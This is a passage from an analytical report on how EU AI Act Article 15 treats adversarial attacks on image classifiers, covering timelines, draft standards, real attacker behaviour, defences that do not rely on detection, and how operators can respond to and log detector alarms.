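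Detection is therefore a legal duty, but only "where appropriate", so one could argue that a particular system does not need a detector, for example because outsiders cannot supply its inputs or training data. The article sets no detection rate, false alarm rate or perturbation budget. It also does not specify how much an attacker in a test should know, although this can determine whether a detector catches nearly all attacks or none.

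Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy. For the sign reader, that figure could be correct without showing what happens when someone adds a sticky note to a sign. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness, but does not require them.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial causes of unexpected outputs from natural ones, such as data that differ from the training data. Article 15 of the Act makes a similar division, covering faults mainly in paragraph 4 and attacks in paragraph 5. When an alarm goes off, the operator usually cannot tell which kind of cause triggered it, so the same fallback has to work for both.

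These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of Article 15. The table shows the current position.

| System | When Article 15 applies |
| --- | --- |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as biometric identification | From 2 December 2027 |
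| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in cars, aircraft and machinery | Not directly; the law for each sector is due to include matching requirements |
| Systems on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Such older systems, if intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A manufacturer can keep selling new units of an older model after the deadline, as long as at least one unit was on the market in time and the design stays the same. A medical imaging product launched in July 2028 could therefore remain on sale for years without meeting Article 15. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the expected date for the Act to take full effect, but hospitals may still be buying older designs then.

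The amendment also allows the Commission to limit some requirements, including Article 15, for products whose own safety laws give equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

If a high-risk system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and meets that law's conditions, regulators will treat it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This saves manufacturers from proving the same thing twice. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first standard supporting the law came out on 18 November 2026. Ordinary product security deals mostly with things like passwords and software updates, so a buyer who cares about adversarial examples should check whether the manufacturer's declaration covers them.

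### Standards and advice

The law leaves the technical detail to standards. These are voluntary, but if the EU's Official Journal lists one as supporting the Act, regulators presume that a company following it meets the matching requirement.

The standard for paragraph 5, *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282, May 2026), is still a draft. It comes from CEN and CENELEC, Europe's main standards organisations, and has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial attacks. It also covers how to test a system against attack, including what to assume about the attacker's knowledge and what counts as a pass.

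The draft defines detection broadly. Detection can take place during training or in use, and it can rely on monitoring, the system's behaviour, characteristics of the data or deviations from normal operation. A provider that cannot reasonably use a particular technique may choose another if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. The draft does not guarantee protection against every attack. This is realistic given how often detectors fail, but it means a company could follow the standard and still have a detector that an informed attacker can evade.

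The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", but the Act covers any input designed to cause the model to make a mistake. A provider who tested only for small perturbations could miss an attacker who crops or blurs a picture. A careful provider should therefore test against the draft's definition of "model evasion", which is wider and doesn't limit the size of the change.

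Germany's standards institute, DIN, gave the public until 15 July 2026 to comment on the draft cybersecurity standard (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Under a temporary measure described by CEN and CENELEC (2025), an AI standard can skip the final vote if the public comment stage goes well, and the comments are then left for the next version. If the cybersecurity standard skips the vote, a weakness that someone spotted in its detection clauses could remain in the first edition.

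Other AI standards are further along. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the EU's Official Journal now lists EN 18286, a quality management standard for high-risk systems. A company can use EN 18286 to organise testing and record-keeping, but it is not a cybersecurity standard.

Most other official documents are advice. NIST's taxonomy of attacks is voluntary, and here it mainly helps developers describe which attacks a test covered. The British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, is also voluntary and asks operators to monitor how their systems behave. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, guidance from a German research institute, suggests using an alert system to show compliance. The system would detect unusual behaviour and warn people when performance drops. This is sensible for ordinary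 faults, but it would probably miss the sticky-note backdoor, which hardly affected performance.

### How real attackers work

One objection is that few attackers need tiny perturbations. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues argue that most work on defences studies an abstract game unconnected to any specific security problem. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. A car that cannot cope with a missing sign is unsafe anyway, and a detector for altered pixels will not make it safer.

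Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about software and copyright. Malware only has to get past the scanner, so it does not have to resemble a particular harmless program. Someone uploading a pirated film can rotate the picture or distort it in some new way without caring whether viewers notice.

Recorded cases mostly support this view. "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2023), by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, is the study of phishing pages cited in NIST's taxonomy. It found only simple edits to images, and adversarial examples made up about 2% of the pages examined.

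Known cases of poisoning were crude too. Users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be offensive by sending it plainly offensive messages. Cinà and colleagues describe how extremists labelled pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search. Anyone who looked at the labelled pictures could have seen the problem. Better statistics would have added little, but checking strangers' submissions before using them might have prevented both incidents.

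These records are seriously biased, however, because they contain only attacks that somebody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues examined pages that the phishing detector had marked as uncertain, so their sample would have missed any page that made the detector confidently wrong. Gradient-based attacks are good at producing such pages. The absence of subtle attacks from the record is therefore only weak evidence that nobody uses them, though it also gives no reason to think they are common.

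Most attackers will probably choose the easiest method that works, which for now is often a crude one. But good filters against crude attacks give attackers a reason to try subtle ones, which are getting easier to make. Attacks computed on public models now often work on commercial ones, and AI agents can write attacks that used to require an expert.

A defender should therefore check for crude manipulation first and treat faint perturbations as a growing risk. Some measures help against both. In the driving example, checking against the map exposes a conflict whether the attacker has put a sticky note on the sign, added a faint computed pattern to it or removed it.

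### Protection that does not depend on an alarm

Another objection is that developers may be wrong to focus on detection. Tramèr's theorem implies that reliably detecting altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, so a developer might do better to make the model itself more robust.

The theorem concerns a system that has only the input to work with, so it is less discouraging than it sounds. A system can also use evidence that the attacker may not control, such as a map, a second type of sensor, an account history or a record of where the data came from. Much of the practical value of detection probably comes from such evidence.

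Robust training does not depend on detecting attacks, but even the best CIFAR-10 classifiers trained this way misclassify about a quarter of images under attack, and they give no warning when they do.

Certified defences cover only changes within a specified limit. A certificate for changes of up to 4/255 does not apply to a sticky note, which can change some pixels from nearly black to bright yellow. There is also no proven way to remove a backdoor from an ordinary image network without first finding it.

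Keeping a model private may help less than it once seemed to. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues thought it might be practical to defend an unpublished model against attackers who could send it few or no queries. In the recent attacks on commercial models, the attackers computed their changes without querying those models at all.

Training data are easier to protect in this way. Cinà and colleagues recommend letting only trusted people change or approve the data, and collecting them at random times and places so that an attacker cannot easily predict which records will enter the training set. This adds work and may exclude useful public data. It also does not stop a trusted contributor who is malicious.

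Limiting what a model may do is often the most dependable protection, because it works even when both the model and the detector fail. For example, a separate program could limit the car to 20 km/h at every junction where it does not clearly have priority, regardless of the sign reader's output. A car at 20 km/h has only 16% of the energy it would have at 50 km/h, so a collision would do far less damage. The limit adds about five seconds for each 50 metres driven at the lower speed. Similar limits could stop a payment system from approving large sums, or a medical system from ruling out a disease without a doctor's review.

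The AI Act leaves room for this approach. The draft standard from CEN and CENELEC defines a "control" as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack, so a speed limit of this kind seems to qualify. The separate duty to detect attacks where appropriate would still apply.

These alternatives all leave the operator unaware of the attack. A robust model may resist the first thousand attempts and fail on the next, without anyone having learned from the earlier ones. This is the strongest reason to have a detector even in a system that would be reasonably safe without one.

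One way to decide how much to rely on a detector is to estimate the harm if it missed every attack. If the harm would be tolerable, an imperfect detector is a useful extra. If people could die, the developer should first reduce what the model can do on its own, because no detector for faint changes to photographs has a good enough record to be trusted with lives.

### Responding to an alarm

A detector's usefulness depends on how the system responds to its alarms. The simplest response is to refuse the input. On a website that accepts photographs, a false alarm would then make a user upload again. In a hospital, it could delay a diagnosis. A self-driving system cannot refuse input while the car is moving, because it must control the car at every moment.

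Refusals also give an attacker information. Someone who gets the message "suspected attack" can keep changing the picture slightly and trying again until it passes. A service can make this harder by showing the same message for every kind of failure and limiting the number of attempts, but honest users will then have more trouble understanding what went wrong.

Some attackers will be satisfied if the system refuses inputs. A competitor who wants to make a service unusable can do so by setting off a detector that is as easy to trigger as CCAT's.

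Falling back on a simpler system avoids some of these problems. The car can follow its map or slow down, and a factory robot can stop. But if every alarm caused hard braking, someone could cause rear-end collisions by putting up a sticker that triggers the detector. Slowing down gently at first and braking hard only when other evidence agrees would reduce this risk, but the car would react later to a real attack. The fallback also needs to be different enough from the main system. A second network trained on the same pictures may make the same mistake, because adversarial examples that fool one network often fool others.

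Human review works better than studies of human vision might suggest. Reviewers rarely notice a faint perturbation, but if the system asks them what the picture contains, they will usually answer correctly, because the change that misleads the model has little effect on them. It is much harder for them to tell whether someone has altered the picture. Medical scans need a specialist reviewer, which makes each false alarm expensive. Human review is too slow for a car, which at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres in the 30 seconds a review might take.

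An attacker can also overload the reviewers. Suppose a service has four reviewers who each work eight hours a day and spend 30 seconds on each alarm. Together they can check 3,840 alarms a day. An attacker sends 20,000 harmless pictures designed to trigger the detector, along with one real attack. If the reviewers check them in random order, they have about a 19% chance of reaching the real attack that day. The service must then either hold back the unchecked pictures, which stops it from working normally, or let them through, probably including the real attack.

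People who see mostly false alarms stop paying attention. Hendrycks and colleagues call this alarm fatigue and want detectors with few false alarms as well as few misses. An attacker could exploit it by triggering harmless alarms for weeks, until the operators raise the alarm threshold, and then attacking.

Good logs let a system's operators find out later what happened. A useful record contains the model's version, its answer, the detector's score and the file exactly as it arrived, since a resized copy may no longer contain the perturbation. Keeping everything is expensive, though. A million pictures a day at 200 kilobytes each take up 200 gigabytes, whereas 10,000 flagged ones take up only 2. But if a service keeps only flagged pictures, it cannot examine the attacks that its detector missed. One compromise is to keep all pictures for a few days and flagged ones for longer. The logs also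 need protection because they may contain private photographs or medical data.

The investigation should first establish whether there was an attack, since a dirty lens or a new camera can also trigger a detector. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that detectors could help by showing where an anomaly came from and whether it is likely to be dangerous. An investigator can run the stored file through other models and look for similar files from the same source. If the picture is unaltered and the model still gets it wrong, the investigator should check the training data next. Cinà and colleagues recommend keeping audit trails that record who changed which data, so that a company can find a malicious contributor and withdraw their access.

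Automatic punishment is risky because attackers can make innocent people look guilty. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a company that floods a customer with spam containing a competitor's name. The customer's filter learns to associate the name with spam and blocks the competitor's genuine emails. A service can reasonably hold a suspicious message or picture as soon as a detector flags it, but it should wait for the investigation before it blocks an account, deletes a contributor's data or retrains the model on flagged examples.
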